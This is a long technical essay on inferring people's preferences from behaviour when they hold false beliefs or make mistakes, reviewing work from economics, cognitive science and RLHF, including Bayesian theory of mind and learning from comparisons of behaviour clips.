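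A perfectly accurate model of the chess player would leave its back row unguarded whenever she does. To play better than she does on her behalf, an assistant has to identify which parts of her play to discard. Only a model of her mistakes specifies that, so Christiano calls it "the main affair." Researchers can't train this model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because a model can predict her decisions accurately without separating what is good in them from what is bad.

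Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that existing methods of inverse reinforcement learning perform well enough without recovering the true reward. Christiano would largely agree where the aim is to match an expert, or where the domain is so narrow that people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is narrow enough, but designing a city is not. Preferences look easy to infer in chess because the rules define winning and we assume that players want to win.

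Christiano also worries that the most principled answer to what a human brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which is no use to anyone trying to help that person. Alternatively, cognitive scientists might conclude that the question was never well defined. Armstrong and Mindermann's regret bound, by contrast, assumes that the person has a true reward function, though the assistant might fail to infer it.

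### Agreement about mistakes

Yet people seem to solve this problem all the time. Spectators at the chess game would agree at once that the player had blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and aren't learned from observation. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

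This seems the right answer, but it also makes the result less discouraging. If people already share the assumptions, engineers don't have to invent them, but they do have to state them precisely enough for a machine. That could be hard if judging other people's mistakes is like social skill, which comes easily to most people but is very hard to program. People also agree less about harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about lotteries.

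An observer could also ask the chess player, who would presumably say that she had blundered. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested something similar in a laboratory. They gave people an incentive to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices conflicted with an axiom she had endorsed, she could reconsider. Many people wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them.

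People can recognise some of their own mistakes, but revising a judgement is also behaviour. The chess player's policy includes saying "I blundered", so the degenerate explanations already cover it. An observer who gives her second thoughts more weight than her first has to assume that reflection brings people closer to their values. That is plausible but not always safe. In the study of the lottery puzzle, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after the experimenters argued for one of the answers. Their considered view might have depended on which argument they heard.

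### Looking inside the agent

Theorem 1 concerns policies, and two agents with the same policy can work differently inside. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper illustrates this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house of kings and tens. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently. She calls rather than folding. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot and has judged from his manner that he holds the better hand. Her call is the same in both cases, although her beliefs are different and her values are opposite.

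The appendix then gives a short program for each version. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Someone who could read her program would know which Alice was playing. They could also tell the programs apart by watching other hands, since with strong cards and a timid Bob, the first program calls and the second folds. But those hands alone would not show what either Alice wanted, because the first program's policy also fits an Alice who wants to lose and has a reversed planner. The program's code is evidence against that explanation, because it computes a chance of winning and acts on it without reversing anything.

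The inspection works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three relevant levels of access to an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's complete input-output behaviour, which is all that Theorem 1 allows. White-box knowledge adds the internal components and their connections. Structured white-box knowledge adds what those components mean, for example that one holds beliefs and another preferences.

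Internal evidence therefore does answer part of the argument. It can show that a degenerate explanation describes a calculation the agent never performs. But Alice's program doesn't come with trustworthy labels, and a brain has none at all, so someone has to decide which component to count as a preference. There may be no such component, if "preference" is only a useful way of describing what many parts do together. (Researchers can inspect AI models far more closely than brains, but the problem of labels remains.)

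### What bets on a coin reveal

The assumption that an observer adds can be very modest. A gambler who expects tails after a run of heads is a good test of how much one assumption achieves. Kőszegi and Rabin use her in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* to show that a mistake can help reveal a preference, and the bets they give her are in dollars.

| Previous flips | The bet she chooses | The bet she turns down |
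|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |
| None | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |
| None | $90 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails |

If we assume only that she prefers more money to less and doesn't care which side lands, she would never choose the bet in the first row if she thought the coin was fair. Both bets would then offer an even chance of $120, but the one she turns down pays $90 otherwise, instead of $85. That makes it better however she feels about risk, so dislike of risk can't explain her choice. She must think that tails is more likely, which is false because the coin is fair. If every dollar is worth the same to her, her probability q of tails satisfies 85(1 − q) + 120q > 120(1 − q) + 90q, so q is above about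 54%.

As with the berries, her mistake helps reveal what she likes. After three heads, she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to have the oranges on tails, the side she expects, so she likes oranges better than apples.

The assumption that a bettor prefers more money to less and doesn't care which side of the coin her money is on also excludes the degenerate explanations. A bettor with zero reward doesn't prefer more money to less, and a bettor with reversed reward prefers less. A bettor who simply enjoys making whatever bets she makes does care which side her money is on. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that no choice could refute this last explanation, but they reject it as "wacky".

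They argue that economists who assume full rationality also need assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify. Suppose someone always chooses cake over a painful death. If her well-being depends on which options she has, she might still be happiest when a painful death is her only option. Asking her to choose between menus wouldn't test this, because she would then have an alternative to the painful death. Everyone dismisses this possibility for reasons other than her choices.

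The same method extends to the gym member's mistake about herself. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes someone who bets on whether she will later exercise or watch television, and receives a small payment only if she does what she bet on. If she bets on exercise and then always watches television, she has lost money by misjudging what she would do. If she had meant to waste her membership, she would have bet on television. The inference is weaker if she sometimes exercises, because she may have bet on exercise to give herself an incentive.

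Finding a mistake doesn't always reveal what someone wants. A pregnant woman would choose to give birth without anaesthetics and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labour. If she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, her later choice is the better guide to her welfare, but if she judged it correctly and then lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, the earlier choice is better. Her bets and choices show that she mispredicted herself, but not which explanation is right. Kőszegi and Rabin would look for other situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour. Their method also requires bets on an event, such as a coin flip, that doesn't affect how much the person values money. An investor's bets on the stock market, like Mr Smith's on the operation, partly reflect in which outcomes she would need the winnings most.

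### Assumptions in human feedback

Much recent work has moved from watching what people do to asking them what they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one reason for using feedback, because researchers generally can't identify rewards robustly from demonstrations. But giving a judgement is also behaviour, and people can judge wrongly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026) that every such method assumes some model of how people's preferences arise from their reward function, and that a poor model may produce a poor estimate of that function.

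Some researchers have tested whether they could influence people to express preferences in the way a chosen model requires, rather than looking for a better model of people. If this works, designers can make their assumption true instead of hoping that it is. But the influence must change only how people report their preferences, not what they prefer, and people's answers alone wouldn't show which had changed.

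## Methods that estimate beliefs and preferences together

We can't separate what people believe from what they want using their behaviour alone, so a method that estimates both needs further assumptions. An observer might assume that people believe what they see and don't walk further than they need to. The observer might also first watch them pursue a known goal, or ask them what they expect. The assumptions behind any of these approaches can be false, but most are weaker than rational expectations, and some are easy to check.

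### The student and the food trucks

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others theory of mind. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models this ability. In its example, a student leaves his office to get lunch from one of three food trucks, which sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. The campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

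People who watch an animation of this walk conclude that he likes Mexican food best and that he expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears. They could reach this conclusion by elimination. There are six ways to rank three trucks. If Korean food were his favourite, he would have stopped at the first truck, which rules out two rankings. If he preferred Lebanese food to Korean, he would not have turned back, which rules out three more. The only ranking left puts Mexican first, Korean second and Lebanese third. A student with that ranking had no reason to go round the building unless he thought the Mexican truck might be there.

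We can infer the order of his preferences from his walk, but less about how confident he was, because a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief. Suppose finding the Mexican truck would have been worth 4 more to him than a Korean lunch, after allowing for the distance, and a wasted trip would have left him 1 worse off. The detour was worthwhile if 4q was greater than 1 − q, where q is the probability he gave to the Mexican truck being there, so q must have been above 20%. If he loved Mexican food so much that finding the truck was worth 9 more, q only had to be above 10%.

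Baker and colleagues call their model Bayesian theory of mind. It treats the student as an agent in a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which he can't see the whole state of the world and has to plan with probabilities. Each truck has a utility for him, each step has a small constant cost, and he makes softmax choices. Let b₀ and b₁ be his beliefs before and after he looks around, d his desires, o what he sees, s the true situation and a his action. The observer's conclusion after a single action is then

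P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would act as he did. The second describes how he revises his beliefs when he sees something, and the third describes what he can see from where he stands. The last contains the observer's starting probabilities, which are roughly uniform over a grid of possible beliefs and desires.

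The second and third factors let the observer separate beliefs from desires. The observer can tell from the student's line of sight at which step the student found out what was behind the building, and can compare the student's movements before and after that step. The model also assumes that desires stay constant during a walk, so a change of direction has to come from a change of belief. The road report made the same kind of comparison possible in the commuter example, but here the student gets the new information by turning a corner.

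If he goes straight to the Korean truck, an observer can't tell whether he likes Korean food best or assumed that his favourite truck wasn't coming that day.

### How well the model matches human judgement

Baker and colleagues made 78 animations of this kind and set aside five that didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of their model and of three simpler ones.

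| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second and third rows show how beliefs and desires depend on each other. If the student always knows where the trucks are, he has no reason to go and look, so the model can't explain the detour and also misjudges what he wanted. If walking takes no effort, he might go round the building whatever he expected to find there, so the detour is no longer evidence of a belief. The last model links movement towards a truck with wanting it or expecting it to be there. It did almost as well as the full model on beliefs, though its predictions fell mostly into two clusters, and it was the worst of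 the four on desires.

In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the agent's desires. They told 176 participants that the agent preferred an Afghan food cart to a Burmese one and liked a Colombian one least, and that the first two might be closed. The participants couldn't see the carts and had to use the agent's path to work out where each one was. In one case, the agent looks north, walks on until the western spot comes into view, and then returns to the north and eats there. Most people inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west but closed, which leaves the Colombian cart in the east. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.91.

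An experimenter can fix the beliefs instead. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had people play a treasure-hunt game and told them that another player, the expert, already knew which wizard was carrying an amulet that both players might need. Assuming that the expert was informed was safe because the experimenters had made the expert informed. Someone who watched the expert for a few steps could often work out where the expert was heading and which wizard to visit. In an experiment with 222 people, the model's predictions of how long players would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they did. Two halves of the participants had a correlation of 0.80 with each other, so the model could hardly have done better.

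All these correlations measure agreement with other observers, and people can agree about someone's state of mind and still be wrong. The student in the animation was a triangle on a screen, so there was no real state of mind to compare the judgements with. Baker and colleagues think people may well plan efficiently when they walk somewhere to get food, in which case such judgements would often be accurate. But they also suggest that people may keep assuming others are rational in settings where those others plan badly.

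Still, the model includes some of the normative assumptions that people share about each other, stated precisely enough for a computer to use, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires. These assumptions limit what it can infer. The model has utilities for the trucks and a penalty for each step, but no term for enjoying a walk. If the student went round the building to stretch his legs, the model would infer that he had been looking for a truck.

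### Ignorant and inconsistent agents

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who can miss what they want either because they have false beliefs or because they discount hyperbolically, like the gym member. In the model, a person has initial beliefs, utilities, a noise parameter, a discount strength k and a type, which specifies whether she discounts and, if so, whether she is naïve or sophisticated about it. The observer starts with uniform probabilities over a limited range for each of these and updates them all together as he watches her move.

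Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop, and reaches the café. If both discount hyperbolically, Alice is naïve, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation, while Beth is sophisticated, meaning she foresees this and plans around it.

On this account, Alice's failure to reach the café is evidence that she values it more than the doughnut. Suppose that k is 1, the doughnut has a utility of 6, a café meal has a utility of v, and the café is two steps past the shop. Four steps before the shop, the doughnut's discounted value is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 and the meal's is v ÷ 7, so she heads for the café if v is above 8.4. At the shop door, the values are 6 and v ÷ 3, so she gives in if v is below 18. If this explains her walk, the café meal is worth between 1.4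 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnut she ate.

Beth may have taken her route for a reason other than temptation. It also passes a noodle shop that is closed, and if she thought the shop was open, she may have been on her way there and settled for the café. The observer's conclusions about her taste in noodles depend on what he thinks she believed. If she was confident that the shop was open, she probably likes noodles very much, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of whether she likes them.

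Evans and colleagues asked people to explain walks like these. Seventy-one participants, who knew nothing about the person's tastes or knowledge, wrote explanations that mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For both walks, the three kinds of explanation that the model ranked highest were also the three that people gave most often. But in another experiment, 120 participants knew that the person had accurate beliefs and had already seen her choose the café twice. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the most plausible explanation. Knowing what someone believes can let an observer draw a conclusion about her self-control that her path alone wouldn't support.

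The third experiment is less convincing. Fifty participants saw someone eat at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, with the café visit following Beth's roundabout route. A model without inconsistent discounting implies that this person prefers doughnuts. The paper's model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. The paper describes this as a majority, but the margin of error is 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly divided. The 59% also depends on the starting probabilities, and rises if the observer considers very noisy choices less likely.

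A short list of possible errors makes the separation possible in this model. Alice can be misinformed, impatient or erratic, each only within set limits. If she went into the doughnut shop because she saw a friend through the window, the model has to attribute the visit to a taste for doughnuts, a weakness for them or noise. Evans and colleagues call their work a first step, and one of their priorities for later research is to find a standard for judging such algorithms other than the inferences that people make.

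### Learning the mistakes from known goals

An observer can measure people's mistakes more directly if he already knows what they are trying to do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine apply this idea to people who misunderstand the machine they are controlling. The observer first watches a user perform tasks with known goals and looks for beliefs about how the controls work that would make her actions sensible. He then holds those beliefs fixed and infers her goals in other tasks.

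Suppose a new user steers a drone by sending it a list of moves before take-off. She thinks each move carries the drone 1 metre, but each carries it 2. When her instructor asks her to land it on a mat 6 metres away, she sends six moves and it lands 12 metres away. Since he knows she was aiming for the mat, he can work out what she believes about the moves. Later she sends four moves without telling anyone where she wants the drone to go, and it flies 8 metres. An observer who assumes she understands the controls will conclude that she wanted it to fly 8 metres, while one who accounts for her mistaken belief will conclude that she wanted 4. An assistant that made the second inference could stop the drone at 4 metres.

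Knowing the user's goal isn't enough by itself to infer her beliefs. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, an observer who knows the rewards and the discount factor still has to infer 360 unknown probabilities from 30 observed quantities. The drone example is easy only because the user is wrong about a single number. In harder cases, the observer has to restrict the mistakes he considers or watch her pursue more goals. Each new goal adds 30 observed quantities and, if her beliefs haven't changed, no new unknowns, so matching the 360 unknowns would take at least twelve goals.

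The user's beliefs may well change, though, because people learn to use controls by practising. If the first flight taught her that each move covers 2 metres, she wanted the drone to go 8 metres on the second flight, but the assistant would stop it halfway. An observer can guard against this by testing her again on a known goal, although she may learn from that test too.

The same problem arises when people only comment on what a machine does. Gong and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that earlier reward-learning methods implicitly assume the person has correct beliefs about how the robot's actions work. If she thinks a wheeled robot can climb stairs, she may rate it poorly for taking the ramp. Someone who assumes she understands the robot would wrongly infer that she dislikes ramps.

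In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the agent's whole planner, rather than looking for one kind of mistake. In one version, the network first learns from tasks with known rewards, and the researchers then use it to infer unknown rewards from new behaviour. In the other version, they know none of the rewards. They start with a network that plans almost rationally, then adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour.

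They tested both versions on simulated agents with known biases, such as short-sightedness. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but a neural network only approximates planning, and its errors cancelled part of the gain.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to both versions. The first relies on known rewards and on agents who make the same kinds of mistake in every task, and the second assumes from the start that agents are nearly rational. Known rewards seem the safer basis, since the experimenter can often set them. With people, it is difficult to find practice tasks that reveal the mistakes they make elsewhere, since someone who plans well in a simple maze may still plan badly for retirement.

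### Two approaches from economics

Observers can also ask people what they believe. Economists usually assumed rational expectations when they inferred preferences from choices. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued that economists should instead ask people for their expectations as probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices.

A survey would settle the case of the commuter, whose choices showed only that g + 10q = 3, where g is her enjoyment of the coastal scenery and q is the probability she gives to the short road being closed. If she says that q is 20%, then g is 1. But many people round their survey answers to convenient numbers, and some say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. An observer who took an answer of 50% literally would calculate that g is −2 and conclude that she dislikes the coastal scenery.

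He can test her answer by adding the road report. If q is 20% and g is 1, a report that the short road is open makes the coast road worth 1 less to her than the short one. By the softmax formula, she should then take the coast road on 27% of mornings. If q really is 50% and g is −2, she should take it on only 2%. The test assumes that she believes the report, but an observer with both her answers and her reactions to news is more likely to notice that something is wrong than one with either alone.

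The other approach fixes the reward and infers the beliefs, as in a study of tennis servers that Rawat and Rust report. A professional player presumably wants to win, so if she favours one direction of serve, she probably thinks it gives her a better chance.

With the softmax formula, an observer can use her choices to infer how much more likely she thinks one serve is to win the point than the other. Count winning a point as 1 and losing it as 0, and suppose her noise parameter σ is 0.05 and she sends 73% of her serves to the receiver's left and 27% to the right. The natural logarithm of 0.73 ÷ 0.27 is about 1, so she must think that serving to the left is 5 percentage points more likely to win the point. If match records show that both directions win equally often against this receiver, she is overrating the left. The observer can't tell from her choices whether she expects to win 60% of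 points or 70%. The observer also needs to know σ, because if it were 0.1, the same serves would imply a difference of 10 points.

The analysis can drop rational expectations, and even test them, because it assumes that the player wants to win. That is reasonable for a professional in a match, but it could be wrong on a particular day. If serving to the right hurts her shoulder, the observer will mistake her wish to avoid pain for a false belief about where to serve. Outside games, few people have a single goal that an observer could write down in advance, so this approach seems harder to extend than Manski's.

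### Neural networks that represent beliefs

More recent work replaces hand-written models of the agent with neural networks trained on many examples. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated campus with 24 places, four for each of six activities such as studying, eating and exercising. Each walker has fixed preferences. All the places are open, but a walker may wrongly believe that some are closed. On each trip she picks an activity and then a place for it that she believes is open.

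The network estimates a walker's desires from ten of her past trips. It estimates her beliefs by comparing these with five recent trips, since if she has lately avoided a place she used to visit, she probably thinks it is closed. A final component uses both estimates and her path so far to predict where she is heading. The training data consisted of 2,040 trips by 15 walkers, and the simulator supplied each walker's true desires, beliefs and destination.

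Those labels, together with the fixed preferences, make it possible to separate beliefs from preferences. In the simulation, a change in where someone goes can't come from a change in what she likes. A real student who stops visiting a café may think it has closed, or she may no longer like the coffee. Doering and colleagues explicitly don't claim that anyone could identify the beliefs from behaviour alone.

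When the researchers removed the belief component and retrained the network, it predicted destinations almost as well as before, to within 1 percentage point. Removing the desire component made the predictions much worse. The belief component added little because the walkers have few false beliefs, so the result doesn't show that beliefs are unimportant to them. A walker believes that at most 5 of the 24 places are closed, and on some trips she thinks they are all open. A belief that the gyms are shut also makes no difference on a day when she wants lunch. If she chose all six activities equally often, she would think at least one place for her chosen activity was closed on only about one trip in five, averaged across the eight patterns of belief in the training data. On some of those trips she would have picked an open place anyway, and her path so far is a strong clue to where she is going.

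An observer who only wants forecasts could therefore leave beliefs out, but needs them to predict what people would do if their beliefs changed, such as how many more would take the underground if they thought it was safe.

Doering and colleagues tested this use by editing the network's estimates when a walker was halfway along her path. Replacing her estimated desires with a set written for a different activity moved about 34 percentage points of predicted probability towards places for that activity. But editing her estimated beliefs to mark her actual destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by an average of only 1.5 points for walkers from the training data and 2.4 points for new ones. In the simulator, someone who believes a place is closed never goes there, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The network's predictions therefore depend on its "belief" component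 far less than the walkers' choices depend on their beliefs.

The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few false beliefs for the network to learn from, so they trained another version on data with up to 12 places believed closed. They measured how well it found those places with the F1 score, which is 1 if the network flags all of them and nothing else. The score rose from 0.39 to 0.52. But F1 also rises automatically when there are more such places. By my arithmetic, a network that flagged every place would have scored 0.24 on the original data and 0.46 on the new data, so the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks.

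Real behaviour doesn't come with labels for beliefs. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) try to infer beliefs without such labels, using data on how people responded to disasters such as wildfires. Their model gives each resident several beliefs, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured", which influence one another and change as news arrives. It learns these beliefs from what residents observed and what they did, such as looking for information, preparing or leaving.

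Without labels, the data don't determine whether a variable in the model represents a belief or its opposite. Suppose a variable is usually 1 when people leave and 0 when they stay. Swapping the two values, and adjusting the rest of the model to match, gives identical predictions, as with the reversed chess player, so 1 could mean either that the resident thinks her home is in danger or that she thinks it is safe. Chen and colleagues use a large language model to choose between the two. They give it prompts in which the resident either did or did not already hold the belief, and use the difference between its internal representations of the two prompts to decide which value means "yes". The meaning of the variable then comes from the language model, and ultimately from how people write about fires and danger.

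They also compare the inferred beliefs with what people separately reported, the kind of check that Manski's approach makes possible. A remaining weakness is that the model predicts actions from beliefs alone, with no separate term for what each resident wants. If two neighbours agree about the danger but one stays because she cares more about saving her house, the model could account for the difference only by assigning her different beliefs.

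Most of these methods still fit the behaviour when one of their assumptions is false, so the failure isn't obvious. The observer instead gets wrong estimates of the beliefs or preferences they wanted to measure.

| Method | What the observer holds fixed | What he recovers | What happens if the fixed part is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | Sensible updating, a cost for each step, constant desires | The order of preferences and the initial beliefs | A stroll looks like a search for a missing truck |
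| False beliefs with inconsistent discounting | A short list of possible errors and their limits | Probabilities for tastes, beliefs and types of discounting | A visit to a friend looks like a weakness for doughnuts |
| Mistaken model of the controls | The goals of the practice tasks, and beliefs that don't change afterwards | The user's model of the controls, then her other goals | A user who has learned the controls seems to want something else |
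| Learned planner | Known rewards in some tasks, or an almost rational starting point | The planner and the unknown rewards | Mistakes that the planner has not captured look like preferences |
| Survey of expectations | Stated probabilities that match the ones people act on | Preferences | "No idea" looks like a dislike of the coast |
| Tennis serves | The wish to win and the amount of noise | Differences between believed chances of winning | A sore shoulder looks like a false belief |
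| Simulated walkers | Labels from the simulator and fixed preferences | Desires, places believed closed and destinations | A change of taste looks like a belief that a place is closed |
| Responses to disasters | Meanings from a language model, and one rule from beliefs to actions | Beliefs as they change over time | A resident who cares more about her house seems to see less danger |

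## Taking goals from people who are mistaken about the world

A traveller tells her AI assistant to book the nine o'clock train to Leeds. She thinks it will get her there in time for a meeting at half past eleven, but the operator has cancelled that train. Her instruction combines a goal, being at the meeting, with a false belief about how to get there. In the previous section, observers inferred goals by watching people act on such beliefs. Here the traveller states her goal, and the assistant has to decide what to do with an instruction that won't achieve it.

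If the assistant follows her instruction literally, it tries to buy the ticket and either fails or wastes her money. Literal obedience is predictable and leaves every decision with her, but she misses the meeting. If the assistant acts on the goal it has inferred, it books the 8:40 instead, which works if the inference is right. But she may have chosen the nine o'clock because she planned to prepare with a colleague who was travelling on it, in which case she needs whichever train the colleague takes now.

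The assistant can also ask. Suppose the right train is worth 10 to her, a wrong ticket is worth −5 and an interruption subtracts 1. If p is the probability that the assistant has guessed her goal correctly, booking without asking is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) and asking is worth 9. The assistant should therefore ask unless p is above about 93%. The calculation changes if she is asleep and the last seats are selling, because she could miss the meeting if the assistant waits for her answer.

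The assistant's question has to mention the cancellation. If the assistant only asks whether to book the nine o'clock train, she will say yes, because she still believes it is running. Once she knows it is cancelled, she can revise the order herself, and nobody has to work out what she believed when she gave it.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

A system that learns from thousands of recorded judgements can't correct each person's beliefs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, researchers typically show someone two short clips of a system's behaviour and ask which she prefers. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a false belief affects her answer. A person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She therefore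 prefers a clip of the robot moving left, away from the treasure, to a clip of it moving closer.

A corridor of seven squares gives a numerical example. The robot starts on square 2, earns 10 points for reaching the treasure on square 7, and loses 1 point for each step. In clip A it takes one step left to square 1, and in clip B it takes two steps right to square 4. The corridor ends in a wall, but if it wrapped round, the robot could reach the treasure from square 1 in one step.

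Marklund and Van Roy compare three rules by which a person might score a clip. The *partial return* adds up the rewards in the clip and ignores what comes next:

Σ r(s_t, a_t)

The *cumulative advantage*, which W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed, adds up how far each move falls short of the best one available:

Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)]

Q and V are long-run values, as before, so a perfect move scores 0 and any other move scores less. The *bootstrapped return* adds up the rewards in the clip and then adds the person's estimate of what the robot will earn from the state where the clip ends:

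Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)

| Scoring rule | What she believes | Clip A: one step left | Clip B: two steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Makes no difference | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | The corridor wraps round | 0 | −3 |
| Cumulative advantage | The corridor ends in a wall | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | The corridor wraps round | 8 | 5 |
| Bootstrapped return | The corridor ends in a wall | 3 | 5 |

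The partial return always favours clip A, because A is shorter, so it can't explain why someone who knows about the wall would choose B. Under the other two rules, the choice depends on her beliefs, and here both rules give the same gap between the clips. With softmax choice, a gap of 3 means the person who thinks the corridor wraps round picks clip A about 95% of the time.

A learner given this preference for A will draw a different conclusion under each rule. If it assumes partial return, it has to explain a gap of 3 by rewards inside the clips. Step costs account for only 1, so it may infer that stepping left is worth an extra 2 to her. If it assumes cumulative advantage and its map includes the wall, it infers from her choice that left is the best move in the *real* corridor. That would be true only if she wanted something at the left-hand end, so it infers a large reward there. If it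 assumes bootstrapped return, it estimates r and V separately and can attribute her choice to a high V for square 1. It can then plan with r and its own map instead of V, and send the robot right.

One choice wouldn't separate r from V, since a gap of 3 could come from either. But the learner can compare clips that end on the same square. If one robot goes directly from square 2 to square 4 and another steps left first and comes back, V(4) adds the same amount to both scores. Her preference for the direct route then reflects only the penalty for two extra steps, whatever she believes about the corridor.

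### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove what they call the alignment theorem from two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones, so that she prefers the future with the higher expected total reward. (These futures never end, so the exact definition compares discounted totals as the discount factor approaches 1.) The second is that she has in mind some policy and some transition model, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines coming after it.

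If both axioms hold, some pair of r and V gives bootstrapped returns that rank clips exactly as she does. In every such pair, r also represents her preferences between complete futures, even if the transition model she has in mind is false.

The proof constructs a reward function equal to her own minus the average reward per step that she expects in the long run. That average depends on her beliefs, which may be false, but it is the same in every state, so subtracting it doesn't change how she ranks futures. Her other beliefs affect only V. The proof applies only if she expects the same long-run average wherever the clip ends. She wouldn't if she thought a wrong turn would leave the robot in a pit for ever.

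This result is stronger than inference from a person's own actions usually allows. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, an observer had to find 360 unknown probabilities as well as the rewards. Here the learner needs only 10 values of V, one for each state, because it doesn't have to reconstruct the transition model that produced them. Marklund and Van Roy attribute the advantage to clips including outcomes, which let a person judge to some extent whether her goals are being met. An observer who sees only her actions doesn't get that judgement.

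They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One knew the grid had walls, while the other thought it wrapped round and so put a high value on the other corners. Each compared pairs of three-step clips. After roughly 15,000 comparisons, the typical error in the learned reward was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner recovered the same reward function from both people. Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied V by 2, 4 or 8, and faster when every clip ended on the same square.

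Fifteen thousand comparisons is 600 for each square of a very small grid. A practical system would need a neural network that generalises from one state to another. The simulated people also chose by the rule that the learner assumed, so the experiment tests whether the learner can separate goals from beliefs when its model of how people choose is right, not whether real people choose that way.

That matters because the method fails if people judge by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. Suppose a clip shows the robot on square 1 pushing left against the wall. Someone who judges by bootstrapped return bases her score on what she sees, which is that the robot has used a step and hasn't moved. Someone who judges by cumulative advantage bases her score on what she *thinks* pushing left does, so she gives the move full marks. All three methods would then learn to favour pushing at the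 wall. A real person would probably realise that the corridor doesn't wrap round, but in the model her beliefs stay fixed while she watches. Marklund and Van Roy suggest letting beliefs change as a possible extension.

### Mistaking a means for an end

Learning from comparisons usually assumes that people choose by partial return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this assumption can do great harm even when the person's beliefs are all correct. In its opening example, which resembles the train instruction, someone chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she loves ice cream and thinks vegetables are better for her, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that assumes every choice shows what she enjoys will keep serving vegetables to someone who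 may dislike them.

Suppose people judge by bootstrapped return, and each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state. With enough of these comparisons to connect all the states, the standard method learns the value function V, plus a constant, and treats it as the reward. It therefore rewards states that people value only because something good usually follows them.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state model to show how badly this can turn out. We can illustrate it with a traveller. Ordinary days are worth 0 to her, and on each one she has a 1 in 98 chance of setting off on a trip the next day. A day in transit is worth −1 and leads to a day at her destination, worth 100, after which she returns to ordinary days. A full cycle takes 100 days on average and is worth 99, or 0.99 a day.

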